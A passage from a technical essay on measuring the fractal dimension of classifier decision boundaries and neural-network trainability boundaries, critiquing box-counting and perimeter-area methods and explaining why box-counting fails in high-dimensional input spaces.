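The usual remedy is to try several shifts of the grid at each box size and keep the lowest count. Douglass tries between 4 and 16 shifts, with more for smaller boxes. Bouda and colleagues found that rotation matters too, and instead of trying many grids blindly, they used a pattern search. This tests a few nearby placements, moves to the best one and takes smaller steps when none is better. *Partitioning Schemes and Non-Integer Box Sizes for the Box-Counting Algorithm* (2012) instead averages over all positions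 of the grid. In that study, which concerns a related analysis where boxes have different weights, the averaging accounted for most of the improvement in the fits.

Box sizes that do not divide the image width leave a strip along the edge. *Problems of the Grid Size Selection in Differential Box-Counting (DBC) Methods*, which studies a variant for gray-scale images, shows that ignoring this strip lowers the counts and distorts the estimate. The strip can be almost as wide as a box, so the counts tend to fall most for large boxes, which makes the slope too steep. Using only exact divisors of the width avoids the problem but may leave too few sizes, so it is better to keep the partial boxes at the edge.

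Box sizes should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, for example by making each size twice the last. If the sizes are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 cells, seven of the ten lie above the logarithmic midpoint of about 32, so the fit depends mainly on large boxes.

### The fitting range and the error bar

The slope depends on which box sizes are included in the fit, even for a curve of known dimension. In Douglass's example, one range of sizes might give 1.18 for a Koch curve and another 1.32, when the true dimension is 1.26. A researcher who chooses the range by eye can unintentionally favor the answer they expect.

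Douglass's program automates the choice of which box sizes to fit. It drops either end of the plot if the slope there differs from the middle slope by more than 0.12 or if R² there is below 0.95. It then fits a line to every run of at least three consecutive sizes. When the true dimension is unknown, the program picks the run with the highest R². In tests on known fractals, it picks the run whose slope is closest to the known dimension, provided R² exceeds 0.995. The reported error of 0.11% for the Koch curve therefore shows that some range of sizes gives an accurate estimate, but not that the program would find that range on a boundary whose dimension is unknown.

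A high R² also doesn't show that the range of box sizes is right. For example, the first three points of the sine-curve table lie exactly on a straight line with a slope of 2. R² is also misleadingly high because the counts all come from the same boundary and so are not independent. N must rise as the boxes shrink, so even a curved plot can look nearly straight. Bouda and colleagues make the same objection to studies that use R² as evidence that roots are fractal.

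The standard error of the slope has the same defect. For the circle, the fit without the two largest box sizes has an R² of 0.999 and gives 1.09 with a standard error of 0.02, which is four standard errors from the true value of 1.

Górski, Drożdż and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy analysis of the box-counting algorithm*, tested box-counting on six fractals with known dimensions and found that the real error was up to ten times the standard error of the fit. The real error shrank slowly as they added points. For ordinary fractals in the plane, such as the Koch curve, the typical error was 0.06 with 1,000 points, 0.03 with 10,000 and 0.02 with 100,000. For the graph of a very irregular function, the errors were 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1 for the same numbers of points.

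A boundary that runs across a slice from left to right, with one class above and another below, is such a graph. On a slice 1,024 cells wide, the boundary may have only a few thousand marked cells. If these cells behave like the points in the tests, a difference of 0.1 in estimated dimension between two networks could come entirely from the method.

More cells do not help if the labels are noisy. *Accuracy of the box-counting algorithm for noisy fractals* (2014) adds noise of different strengths to known fractals and finds that the error depends almost entirely on the noise, not on the number of points. On a classifier's slice, such noise likely comes from rounding error where two class scores are nearly equal.

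### Local slopes and tests on known shapes

Plotting the local slopes is the simplest safeguard. When Bouda and colleagues did this for 36 shrub root systems, the slope kept changing with box size, and they concluded that a single dimension described the roots poorly. The slope for a classifier's boundary could also keep changing, in which case it is better to report the table of local slopes than any one number.

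Tests on known shapes are most useful when they include every step, from labeling cells to fitting the line. An artificial classifier can label points by whether they lie inside a circle, which should give a slope of 1, or inside a closed curve made of Koch curves, which should give 1.26. Some test shapes are too easy, such as a Sierpinski triangle that lines up with the grid. Each halving of the box size then multiplies the count by exactly 3, so the grid introduces no error. Shifting and rotating the triangle makes the test more realistic.

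### Neural networks that predict dimension from images

A neural network can also learn to estimate the dimension directly from a picture. In *Characterization of Fractal Basins Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Valle, Wagemakers and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Duffing oscillator, a model of a mass that a periodic force drives back and forth between two wells. Each picture shows which starting states lead to which long-term motion. They computed 5,511 pictures, used most of them to train a standard 152-layer image network, and tested it on 1,102 others. The typical error was 0.012, and each estimate took 0.4 seconds instead of 4.7.

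The network's estimates can't be more reliable than its training labels, which came from box counting. For each label, Valle and colleagues placed 350,000 boxes at random, with sides from 10 to 100 pixels in steps of 10, and averaged ten trials. The network therefore learned to reproduce estimates from box sizes that span only a factor of ten and are unevenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, which favors large boxes. Valle and colleagues also had to shrink the images from 1,000 to 224 pixels across, which loses fine detail.

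All the pictures came from one physical system and most had high dimensions, so the accuracy might not carry over to slices of classifiers. A single predicted number would also not show the change from 2 to 1 that identifies the sine curve. For one slice, prediction saves little time, because labeling a million inputs can take longer than counting the boxes.

### Classifiers with two inputs

In *EDCF*, Gupta, Nagarsekar and colleagues (2025) measured the decision boundaries of simple classifiers in the plane. Some of their data sets consist of two noisy curves, one for each class. In the others, the classifier must separate points on a fractal from random points in the rectangle around it. The fractals are the leaf-shaped Barnsley fern, the Sierpinski triangle and the Sierpinski carpet (a square with smaller and smaller square holes).

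| Training data | Nearest neighbor | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rings with little overlap | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Two rings with more overlap | 1.31 | 1.44 | 1.03 |
| Two sine waves | 1.25 | | |
| Barnsley fern | 1.79 | 1.74 | |
| Sierpinski carpet | 1.08 | 1.02 | |
| Sierpinski triangle | 1.03 | 1.02 | |

Every boundary in the table has a true dimension of 1, including the nearest-neighbor boundary on the fern, which Gupta and colleagues say was correctly identified as fractal. A nearest-neighbor classifier changes its label only on lines halfway between pairs of training points. A decision tree compares one coordinate at a time with a threshold, so its boundary consists of horizontal and vertical segments. With finitely many training points, both boundaries have finitely many segments and therefore dimension 1. The neural networks' boundaries have dimension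 1 for the reasons that apply to all networks built from the usual units.

The high values for the fern reflect the data at scales larger than the gaps between training points. The training set had 4 million random points around the fern, typically about 1/2,000 of the rectangle's size apart, and another 4 million on the fern itself. A nearest-neighbor boundary can follow the outline of the leaves down to roughly that spacing. Gupta and colleagues measured a dimension of 1.83 for the fern's points, close to the 1.79 for the boundary. Boxes much smaller than the spacing would meet only straight segments, and the slope would return to 1.

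The overlapping rings show the effect of the classifier more clearly, because all three classifiers were trained on the same data. Points of both classes are mixed where the rings overlap, and a nearest-neighbor classifier or a deep tree can surround stray points with small islands of their own label, which add boundary at many scales. The neural network's boundary was smoother there, and its box-counting slope was almost the same as for the rings that barely overlap. Noise in the data can therefore make a boundary look fractal even when the underlying pattern is two circles.

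But fractal data do not always produce a rough boundary. On the carpet and the triangle, no slope exceeded 1.08. Gupta and colleagues explain that the tree's boundary on the carpet was too simple to follow the smaller holes.

The same experiments include tests of box counting on sets whose dimension is known. The estimate for the carpet's own points was 1.897, against an exact value of 1.893, and the estimate for the triangle was 1.62, against 1.585. The noisy rings gave estimates between 1.71 and 1.77. These are too low, since noise spreads the points over bands with a true dimension of 2, but an underestimate is expected with only 10,000 points per ring.

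Gupta and colleagues also propose an estimator that counts how many of the eight cells around each boundary cell belong to the boundary. A cell on a thin line has two such neighbors, and a cell inside a filled region has eight. The estimator compares the counts with these two cases and returns a dimension, which was 1 for every boundary. This is correct, but the estimator uses only one cell size and returns only whole numbers, so it cannot detect folds at larger scales. Gupta and colleagues list the choice of grid as a limitation whose effect they did not fully test.

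### The boundary between successful and failed training

Several studies have applied box-counting to hyperparameters (the settings that control training) instead of inputs. Each cell of the image represents one training run, and the boundary separates runs that converge from runs that diverge.

Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, trained a small network with one hidden layer of 16 units and varied the learning rates of its two layers. A learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Sohl-Dickstein zoomed in on the boundary with a series of about 50 images, each 4,096 × 4,096 pixels and at twice the magnification of the last. With one training run per pixel, each series took about 840 million runs, most of them 500 steps long. Sohl-Dickstein then estimated the boundary's dimension in every image with an existing box-counting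 program and took the median.

Sohl-Dickstein tested six set-ups, including tanh and ReLU units, training on small batches and training on a single example. Every set-up showed fine structure over more than ten powers of ten. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025) gives the range of dimensions as 1.17 to 1.98.

Zooming in provides much stronger evidence than a single image. Every magnification requires new training runs, so the detail cannot come from enlarging old pixels. A boundary like the sine curve would look straight after enough zooming. But Sohl-Dickstein chose the regions by hand and warns that this biases the images. Other parts of the boundary are not fractal. For example, if the first layer's learning rate is close to zero, training reduces to linear regression, whose behavior follows a known formula.

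Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, reduced the problem to one weight x and one learning rate. The loss was x² plus a small cosine wave, or x² multiplied by one plus such a wave. Liu divided the range of learning rates into up to 2³² segments and counted those whose ends gave different training outcomes. The estimated dimensions were 0.996 for the added wave and 0.837 for the multiplied one, where the maximum on a line is 1. With x² alone, there is one boundary point, and the method correctly counted one segment at every scale.

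For the added wave, the slope was zero until the wave was strong enough to make the loss non-convex, meaning that it curved downward somewhere. This happens when the amplitude divided by the square of the wavelength exceeds 1/(2π²), or about 0.05.

Unlike ordinary box-counting, Liu's count omits a coarse segment that contains two boundary points, because the segment's ends have the same outcome. Narrow strips of failure can therefore be missing from the coarse counts but present in the fine ones, which makes the slope too steep. The pseudocode above avoids this by marking cells at the finest resolution and then grouping them into boxes.

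Liu also warns that fractal dimension alone may not measure the risk of a failed run, because the width of the affected range of learning rates matters too. A boundary with a high dimension may occupy a range so narrow that hardly anyone would choose a value in it. Liu adds that the absolute values of the dimension may mislead, and gives the example of the rational numbers, which have a box-counting dimension of 1.

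Torkamandi extended the experiments to a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. This one had 95,973 weights and learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. One learning rate applied to its attention layers and the other to its remaining weights. In one region, the boundary had a dimension between 1.96 and 1.98 at four magnifications. In two other regions, the dimension was about 1.82 and 1.56. The dimension varied far more between regions than between magnifications, so no single value describes the whole boundary.

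Values close to 2 need particular care, because random speckle also gives a slope near 2 at every magnification. Torkamandi found the boundary with the Sobel operator, an edge detector that marks pixels on both sides of an edge. This makes the lines thick, which raises the slope. Torkamandi tested the box count on a Sierpinski triangle, where it gave 1.5850, and the edge detector on the Mandelbrot set. Because these tests covered the two steps separately, they do not show how much the thick edges add to the final estimate.

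None of these results implies that a network's decision boundary is rough. Training applies an update rule hundreds of times, and each step can stretch and fold the effect of the previous ones, as in the iterations that generate the Mandelbrot set. After 500 steps, the smallest folds can be too fine for a computer to resolve, which is why the boundary in learning-rate space looks fractal. In exact arithmetic, the tanh network's final loss is still an analytic function of its learning rates, so this boundary becomes smooth at a small enough scale and has a true dimension of 1.

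A classifier usually passes an input through each layer only once, and Hanin and Rolnick's experiments suggest that training rarely makes those layers fold the input space repeatedly. Also, every point in an input slice is an input to the same trained network, whereas each point in a hyperparameter image corresponds to a different trained network.

The boundary between successful and failed training runs can be fractal even when the decision boundary is flat. Sohl-Dickstein found such a fractal boundary in experiments on a network without nonlinear units. The network's output is a linear function of its input whatever the learning rates, so as a two-class classifier with a fixed threshold it would have a flat decision boundary.

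## The perimeter-area method and why square-based formulas can read too high

Box counting treats all the boundary lines on a slice as one set, while the perimeter-area method measures closed regions separately. The perimeter-area method applies when a slice contains many islands, which are patches of one label surrounded by other labels. It estimates the dimension from how fast perimeter P increases with area A from small islands to large ones. Similar formulas use the perimeter and area of a single region, but they need an extra assumption and can give a smooth outline a dimension well above 1.

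### How perimeter grows with area

Suppose that an island has width l and that its outline has dimension D. A ruler of length η fits along the outline about (l/η)^D times, just as covering it takes about (l/η)^D boxes. The measured perimeter is the number of steps times the length of the ruler:

P = c η (l/η)^D = c η^(1−D) l^D,

where c depends on the island's shape. The area is proportional to l². If all the islands have similar shapes and the ruler stays the same, then

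P = k A^(D/2), or ln P = (D/2) ln A + ln k,

with the same k for every island. A plot of ln P against ln A is then a straight line, and D is twice its slope. Smooth outlines give a slope of 1/2, because doubling an island's width doubles its perimeter and quadruples its area.

A Koch island is a triangle with Koch curves for sides. If the smallest segments have length 1, an island of side 27 has a perimeter of 192 and an area of 488, and one of side 729 has a perimeter of 12,288 and an area of about 367,000. The perimeter grows 64-fold and the area 752-fold, so the slope is ln 64 / ln 752 ≈ 0.628, and D is twice that, or 1.256. This is slightly below the exact value of 1.262 because the smaller island has fewer generations of bumps, and the missing bumps would have added a little area.

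The method fails if shape changes with size. Straight strips one cell wide and 10, 100 and 1,000 cells long have perimeters of 22, 202 and 2,002. These perimeters grow almost in proportion to area, so the method gives a D of 1.93 between the first two strips and 1.99 between the last two, although every outline is a rectangle with dimension 1.

The ruler's length must also stay the same. Tripling it reduces the measured length of a Koch curve by a quarter but hardly changes the island's area. Klinkenberg therefore warns against combining perimeters from maps of different scales. Russ (2018), in *The Problem of Perimeter*, goes further and calls the measured perimeter of a real object an artefact of the resolution. So for classifiers, islands from a magnified slice do not belong on the same plot as islands from the original slice.

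### Clouds and holes

Mandelbrot derived the perimeter-area relation, and Lovejoy applied it to clouds in 1982. *A global analysis of the fractal properties of clouds* (Rees, Garrett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Lovejoy found a dimension of 1.35 ± 0.05 for clouds between 1 and 1,000 kilometers across, and that this became the standard value. In a later analysis of the same data, the dimension rose to 1.77 for the largest clouds. Rees and colleagues suspect that holes in the clouds caused the increase.

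DeWitt, Garrett and Rees (2025), in *Toward less subjective metrics for quantifying the shape and organization of clouds*, explain that the method's derivation assumes an island's area does not depend on the resolution, but small holes close up in a coarser image, which increases the area. In their test on 72 satellite images, the dimension rose from 1.41 for the smallest clouds to 1.7 for the largest when they left the holes open. After they filled the holes, it was 1.36 for all clouds together, and its variation with size was not statistically significant. Filling the holes would not have changed the dimension if holes had altered every cloud's area and perimeter by the same factors, so they must affect large clouds more than small ones.

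Label islands can have holes too, such as a patch of "truck" inside a patch of "cat". Filling the hole makes the area suitable for the method but removes part of the decision boundary. The hole can still go into the plot as a separate island with its own perimeter and area.

### Fractured metal and the choice of axes

In 1984, Mandelbrot, Passoja and Paullay used the relation to study broken steel. *Statistical artefacts in the determination of the fractal dimension* (Bigerelle and Iost, 2004) describes the procedure, called the slit-island method. The experimenter plates the broken surface with metal, embeds it in resin and polishes it down parallel to the fracture. The highest points of the steel appear first, as islands in the resin, and grow as the polishing continues. The experimenter measures the islands' perimeters and areas from a microscope image at each stage. If the islands' outlines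 have dimension D, the fracture surface has dimension D + 1.

Many researchers used the method to look for a link between roughness and toughness, with contradictory results. In some studies tougher samples had a higher fractal dimension, in others a lower one, and in others there was no relation. Bigerelle and Iost trace part of the disagreement to the choice of axes. Let s_P and s_A be the standard deviations of log P and log A, and r the correlation between them. Fitting log P as a function of log A gives

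D = 2 r s_P / s_A,

while fitting log A as a function of log P gives

D = 2 s_P / (r s_A).

The two results differ by a factor of r², so even with a correlation of r = 0.95, the same islands can have a dimension of 1.26 by one fit and 1.40 by the other. Fitting log P gives the right answer on average if only the perimeters contain errors, and fitting log A does so if only the areas do. If the errors are of similar size, Bigerelle and Iost recommend the line that minimizes the perpendicular distances to the points.

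Fitting the wrong variable can even reverse a trend. In one set of simulations, the true dimension rose steadily from 1 to 1.4 along with a physical property, the areas spanned a factor of ten, and only the perimeters were noisy. Fitting log P recovered the upward trend. When Bigerelle and Iost fitted log A instead, the estimated trend was downward once the standard deviation of the noise in log₁₀ P exceeded about 0.18, or a factor of 1.5 in the perimeter.

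The bias also depends on the number of islands, their range of sizes and the amount of scatter, so it can distort comparisons between classifiers. For example, if adversarial training left fewer islands or a narrower range of sizes, the estimated dimension could change even if the remaining outlines were just as rough.

Random error also makes D uncertain. In the fracture studies that Bigerelle and Iost reviewed, the perimeters typically scattered by 0.11 in log₁₀ P, and each study used between 15 and 48 islands. With that scatter, 50 islands spread evenly over two powers of ten in area determine D only to within about ±0.11, at 95% confidence. Halving that error would take 200 islands over the same range, or 50 islands spread over four powers of ten.

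### Formulas for a single region

A single island gives one point on the plot, which is not enough to fit a line. A formula for one region must therefore assume a value for k. Olsen, Ramsey and Winn proposed such a formula in 1993 as a measure of landscape diversity. A square has P = 4√A, so if we keep the 4 and let the exponent vary, we get P = 4 A^(D/2), or

D = 2 ln(P/4) / ln A.

Chen (2019), in *Two Sets of Simple Formulae to Estimating Fractal Dimension of Irregular Boundaries*, reports that this formula is widely used in urban and ecological studies. Chen's complaint is that it "sometimes overestimates the boundary dimension", not that it always does. Chen proposes an alternative that places the 4 inside the power, P = (4√A)^D, which gives

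D = 2 ln P / ln(16A).

Each formula gives twice the slope of the line between the points for the region and a reference square on the log-log plot. The square has side 1 in Olsen's formula and side 1/4 in Chen's alternative. Any difference in shape between the region and a square therefore affects the result as if it were roughness.

Chen applied the formulas to an irregular figure with an area of 1515.5 and a perimeter of 295.1. The square formula gives 1.175 and the alternative gives 1.127. A formula of Olsen's type with a circle as its reference shape, D = 2 ln(P/2π) / ln(A/π), gives 1.246. Chen reports no independent estimate of this figure's dimension, so the comparison shows how much the result depends on the reference shape but not which value is most accurate.

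The overestimation is clearer in the outlines of 13 Chinese cities, where some of the results are impossible. The square formula gives 2.06 for Chengde in 2000, although no curve in a plane can have a dimension above 2. The circle formula gives an average of 2.23 for all 13 cities that year. Chen's alternatives put every city between 1 and 2.

Chen considers values from 1 to 1.5 reasonable for boundaries and suggests averaging an estimate with 1 if it is too high. Averaging with 1 moves any number between 1 and 2 into that range, so being in the range does not confirm that the adjusted estimate is correct.

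### Smooth shapes with the wrong dimension

A rectangle 10 units long and 1 unit wide has a perimeter of 22 and an area of 10. Its outline has dimension 1, but the square formula gives 2 ln 5.5 / ln 10 ≈ 1.48. If we measure the same rectangle in tenths of a unit, the perimeter is 220, the area is 1,000 and the square formula gives 1.16. Chen's alternative gives 1.22 in the original units and 1.11 in tenths, so both formulas depend on the unit of length, which a true dimension cannot do.

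The reason becomes clear if we write q = P/(4√A). This number is 1 for a square of any size and does not depend on the unit. In terms of q, the formulas are

D = 1 + 2 ln q / ln A (square formula),

D = 1 + 2 ln q / ln(16A) (Chen's alternative).

For the rectangle, q is 1.74. When A is above 1, both formulas give more than 1 for any shape whose perimeter is longer than that of a square of equal area. The error shrinks only with the logarithm of the area, so a rectangle of 200,000 by 20,000 units still has an estimated dimension of 1.05. Chen's alternative divides by a larger number, which reduces the error without removing it.

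| Shape | Expected dimension | Square formula | Chen's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 1 rectangle | 1 | 1.48 | 1.22 |
| Same rectangle, measured in tenths | 1 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Circle of radius 10 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Koch island of side 729, smallest segments 1 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.21 |

The bias can also be downward. A circle has a shorter perimeter than a square of equal area, so q is below 1 and both estimates are too low. For the Koch island, the square formula is more accurate because the outline is rough and the other formula pulls the estimate toward 1. This agrees with Chen's advice to use Olsen-type formulas only for very irregular boundaries.

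The square formula works for the Koch island because the unit of length equals the smallest segment. Chen's appendix instead keeps the side of the original triangle at 1 while adding smaller and smaller bumps. The perimeter grows without limit, but the area approaches 0.69. Since ln 0.69 is negative, the square formula gives ever larger negative numbers, and Chen's alternative grows without limit. Chen concludes that both formulas are meaningless for true fractals and describes their results as indexes to use when data are scarce.

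The square formula's result for cities also depends on the units. Measuring Chengde's perimeter and area in units a tenth as long would change the result from 2.06 to 1.52. On a classifier's slice, the natural unit is the width of a cell. Using l2 distance in the input space instead would give many islands areas below 1, which would reverse the sign of their error.

A regression avoids these errors when the islands have similar shapes. Rectangles of 10 × 1, 20 × 2 and 40 × 4 lie on a line of slope exactly 1/2 in any unit of length. Their elongated shape affects only k, which the fit estimates from the data.

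### Counting pixel edges

Label images introduce a separate error in the perimeter. A common way to measure an island's perimeter is to count the exposed edges of its cells. For a circle of radius r, this gives about 8r instead of 2πr, which is too high by a factor of 4/π, or about 1.27. Going around the circle, the steps to the right add up to its width, 2r, and so do the steps to the left, up and down. Finer cells do not reduce the error, because the shorter steps in each direction still add up to 2r.

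For a circle with a radius of 100 cells, counting cell edges to measure the perimeter raises the square formula's result from 0.98 to 1.02. In a regression on circles of different sizes, this error adds ln(4/π) to every value of ln P, which moves the line up without changing its slope. Any constant factor in the perimeters or areas also leaves the slope unchanged, but it does not cancel in a formula for a single region.

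The factor can depend on an island's orientation. Counting edges gives the correct perimeter for a square aligned with the grid but overestimates it by a factor of √2 for a square turned by 45 degrees. If the small islands are aligned squares of 100 cells and the large ones are diagonal squares of 10,000 cells, the regression gives D = 1.15 instead of 1. If the orientations are random at every size, the average factor is the same for small and large islands, and only some extra scatter remains.

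Imre (2011) argues that such errors are unavoidable because rotating a shape before digitizing it changes its measured perimeter and area. Imre adds that the errors in perimeter and area are independent, so they can't be relied on to cancel out.

Small islands are a bigger problem because a few cells cannot reproduce an irregular outline. Criscuoli, Rast and colleagues (2007), in *On the reliability of the fractal dimension measure of solar magnetic features*, tested the regression on digital images of known shapes. Of three ways to measure perimeter, they chose counting exposed edges, the only one that was exact for squares aligned with the grid. For Koch islands, the estimated dimension rose from 1.15 among the smallest to about 1.34 among the largest, and a fit to all sizes gave 1.31. Outlines from random rough surfaces gave 1.52 when their theoretical dimension was 1.8, and 1.41 when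 it was 1.6.

Blurring the images lowered the estimates further, from 1.52 to 1.37 and from 1.41 to 1.30. These tests led Criscuoli and colleagues to reinterpret their own images of bright regions on the Sun. The apparent dimension rose from 1.2 to 1.7 as the regions got larger, and earlier researchers had taken similar increases as a sign that large regions have a different structure. Criscuoli and colleagues attribute most of the increase to pixelation. They advise leaving out islands smaller than about 500 to 1,000 cells, whereas earlier work set the limit at some tens of cells.

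### One outline and all outlines together

Pixels may not fully explain the low values for the random surfaces. Klinkenberg cites a study of the contour lines on a surface of dimension 2.5. All the contours together had a dimension of 1.50, but the longest had only 1.32. The perimeter-area method measures the roughness of individual outlines, so it can correctly give a lower number than box counting gives for the whole set.

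DeWitt and colleagues found a large difference of this kind in clouds. In the same images, they measured a dimension of 1.36 for individual clouds and 1.68 when they counted boxes along all the cloud edges. The second number also depends on how many small clouds there are. They propose that the dimension of the whole set is βD, where D is the dimension of a single outline and the number of outlines longer than p falls as p^(−β). With their measured β of 1.26, βD is 1.71.

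Perfect circles can produce the same effect. Suppose there are four times as many circles each time the radius shrinks to a third. Each time the ruler shrinks to a third, a new generation of circles becomes visible, and after enough steps the total measured length grows by a factor of about 4/3 each time, as it does for a Koch curve. The total length therefore scales with a dimension of 1.26, while the perimeter-area method correctly gives 1 for the circles.

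A high box-counting slope on a slice of a classifier's input space might come from jagged outlines or from many small, smooth islands. A perimeter-area slope close to 1/2 on the same slice would suggest the islands are the cause.

The method needs more care for regions that consist of thin branches or loose clusters. Florio, Fawell and Small (2019), in *The use of the perimeter-area method to calculate the fractal dimension*, examined this for aggregates, which are clumps of small particles. They distinguish intrinsic measurements, such as the area the particles cover, from characteristic ones, such as the overall length of the clump. The distinction makes no difference for solid islands, because the covered area grows as the square of the length. In a branching cluster the covered area grows more slowly, so using it in the formula can give the wrong dimension. The one-cell-wide strips are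 an extreme case, and label regions that form long, thin filaments would have the same problem.

### Islands on a classifier's slice

To apply the method to a classifier, a program groups neighboring cells with the same label into regions and measures each region's perimeter and area. It needs a consistent rule for cells that touch only at a corner, which DeWitt and colleagues treat as unconnected.

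Many slices contain too few islands for the perimeter-area method. A plane through three correctly classified images from different classes has at least three label regions, but all three may extend to the edge of the frame. The sine-curve classifier's only boundary runs from one side of the slice to the other, so there is no island to measure. Klinkenberg describes the same limitation for contour lines on a map, which may not close within the study area.

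Regions that the frame cuts off can't be plotted as they are, because part of their area is missing and the straight edge of the frame would count as part of their perimeter. But leaving them out narrows the range of sizes, because large regions are more likely to reach the frame. When DeWitt and colleagues estimated β, they used only size classes in which at least half of the clouds lay completely inside the image. A similar rule would make sense for label islands.

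The method is better suited to the small islands that nearest-neighbor classifiers and deep decision trees can form around stray training points, but resolution limits what it can measure. On a CIFAR-10 slice of side 8 with 1,024 × 1,024 cells, an island of 1,000 cells is about 0.25 wide. That equals the l2 length of the perturbations in Paiton and colleagues' experiments, so following the advice of Criscuoli and colleagues would exclude most islands narrower than those perturbations. A finer grid would help but require more classifications. The method would still leave out the long boundary between the main label regions, which may be the part closest to most real images.

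Separate islands on a slice may also belong to one connected region in the full input space, just as two hilltops above a flood are part of the same land. The number and sizes of the islands therefore depend on where the plane cuts through the space.

The perimeter-area law has no direct form in the full space, where the boundary is not a curve and the label regions have no area. Its formal counterpart relates the (n − 1)-dimensional surface area S of a closed region to its n-dimensional volume V:

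S = k V^(D/n).

For CIFAR-10, D lies between 3,071 and 3,072, so the slope of ln S against ln V lies between 0.99967 and 1. Distinguishing a smooth boundary from the roughest possible one would require measuring that slope to within about 0.0003. It would also require measuring the volumes of many closed regions of different sizes, and doubling a region's width multiplies its volume by 2^3,072, or roughly 10^925.

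## Why box-counting fails in high-dimensional input space

Dividing each side of the CIFAR-10 cube into just two cells gives 2^3,072 boxes, or roughly 10^925. A computer that had checked a trillion boxes a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^30 of them. A finer grid has even more boxes. Burfitt and colleagues use the example of 100 cells per side, which gives 10,000 boxes in the plane but 100^n in n dimensions, or 10^6,144 for CIFAR-10.

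Skipping the empty boxes does not help, because even the simplest boundary meets too many boxes to count. Suppose a classifier compares one color value with the threshold 0.3 and ignores the other 3,071. With two cells per side, its boundary meets half of all boxes.

Gupta and colleagues' neighbor-counting estimator has the same problem. Each cell has 3^n − 1 neighbors in n dimensions, about 10^1,466 for CIFAR-10. The theoretical version of their method needs roughly 3^n data points. They also developed a version for smaller samples, but reported boundary dimensions only for classifiers with two inputs.

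### A flat boundary that looks fractal

Box-counting would fail even with unlimited computing power because of the shape of high-dimensional boxes. Suppose a classifier chooses class A if the average of an image's 3,072 numbers is above 1/2, and class B otherwise. Its boundary is flat and has dimension 3,071. But if we divide each side of the input space in two, the boundary meets every box, because the average is at most 1/2 at each box's darkest corner and at least 1/2 at its brightest.

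At first, shrinking the boxes hardly changes the fraction that meet the boundary. A box of side ε meets the boundary if the average of its center's coordinates is within ε/2 of 1/2. The average of 3,072 random numbers between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of only 0.005, so nearly all boxes of side 1/32, for which ε/2 is about 0.016, meet the boundary.

| Boxes per side | Share of boxes that meet the boundary | Local slope |
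|---|---|---|
| 16 | almost 100% | |
| 32 | 99.7% | 3,072.00 |
| 64 | 86.6% | 3,071.80 |
| 128 | 54.7% | 3,071.34 |
| 256 | 29.2% | 3,071.10 |

At 256 boxes per side, each box is about one brightness step wide, and the slope is still 0.1 too high. This happens because a box of side ε has a diagonal of 55.4ε, so a tilted boundary can cut off a corner far from the box's center. The one-color classifier's boundary is just as flat, but it runs parallel to the sides of the boxes and has a slope of 3,071 at every box size. At the scales that matter for images, the full count therefore depends on the boundary's angle as well as its roughness. Someone who saw only the slopes might mistake a flat, tilted boundary for a fractal one.

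### Sampled points and the ceiling on the count

A program can avoid the full grid by finding points on the boundary and storing only the boxes that contain them. To find a boundary point, it can take two images with different labels and repeatedly halve the line between them, keeping the half whose ends have different labels.

A sample of M points can occupy at most M boxes. Suppose we have a million boundary points whose coordinates vary independently. They all share a single box when there is one box per side, but with two per side there are so many boxes that practically every point has its own. The count jumps from 1 to 1,000,000, a slope of 19.9, and then stays there, so every later slope is zero. A slope of 3,071 over a single halving would require at least 2^3,071 points.

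Points between real images would share more boxes, because neighboring pixels tend to have similar colors. The number of occupied boxes would then rise over several box sizes instead of one, but it still could not exceed the number of points. A million points therefore cannot produce an average log-log slope above 2.5 between boxes of side 1 and side 1/256.

This bias appears even in low dimensions. In *On the fractal dimension of the Duffing attractor* (2013), the box-counting estimate of the dimension of a Duffing oscillator's long-term motion generally kept rising as points were added, although more and more slowly. Datseris and colleagues found that estimates from box occupancy fell further below the expected dimension as the number of variables grew, since the same number of points covers a larger space more thinly.

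### How many points a dimension needs

Counting pairs of points makes better use of a sample than counting boxes. Let C(r) be the share of pairs whose distance is less than r. When r is small, doubling it doubles C(r) if the points are spread evenly along a line, and quadruples C(r) if they are spread evenly over a square. In general, C(r) grows roughly as r^ν, where ν is the correlation dimension. We can read ν from the slope of a plot of ln C(r) against ln r.

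The correlation dimension never exceeds the box-counting dimension. The two agree for an evenly covered Koch curve, but when the points are concentrated in some parts of a set, those parts contribute more pairs and the correlation dimension can be lower. It therefore depends on how the points are distributed as well as on the shape of the set that contains them.

Eckmann and Ruelle (1992), in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, derived a limit on what such a plot can show. N points form about N²/2 pairs. If the largest distance is E, the number of pairs closer than ρE is about (N²/2)ρ^ν. The plot needs at least one pair at that distance, so, leaving out the factor of 2,

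ν ≤ 2 log N / log(1/ρ).

If the plot covers one power of ten in distance, then ρ = 0.1 and the limit is 2 log₁₀ N. Datseris and colleagues calculate that the limit is 5.4 for 500 points, 6 for 1,000, 8 for 10,000 and 10 for 100,000. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, it is 9.4.

To estimate a dimension of 3,071 over a tenfold range of distances, we would need about 10^1,536 points. Over a twofold range, we would still need about 10^462. Datseris and colleagues quote a different rule from Tsonis and colleagues, which requires 10^(2 + 0.4ν) points for a dimension of ν. For a system of dimension 7, this is about 63,000 points, which Datseris and colleagues consider too strict because the range of estimates they got from 10,000 points included the expected value. For a dimension of 3,071, it is about 10^1,230, so the choice between the rules makes no practical difference.

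A log-log plot can look straight even when there are too few points. Datseris and colleagues tested two systems with expected dimensions of about 28 and 32, using 100,000 points for each. Both plots had a clearly straight section, but its slope was too low and it spanned only a factor of 2.7 in distance. Similarly, a plot of sampled boundary points might give a convincing slope of 10. A boundary between solid regions of the CIFAR-10 cube can't have dimension 10, so the slope must reflect the number of points or the sampling method.

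### Distances that hardly vary

Random points in a high-dimensional cube are nearly all the same distance apart. In the CIFAR-10 cube, the squared distance between two points is a sum of 3,072 squared differences, one per coordinate, and the large and small ones mostly balance out. If we draw 1,000 points uniformly at random from this cube, the average distance between them is about 22.6, and nearly all of the roughly 500,000 pairwise distances lie between 21.7 and 23.6.

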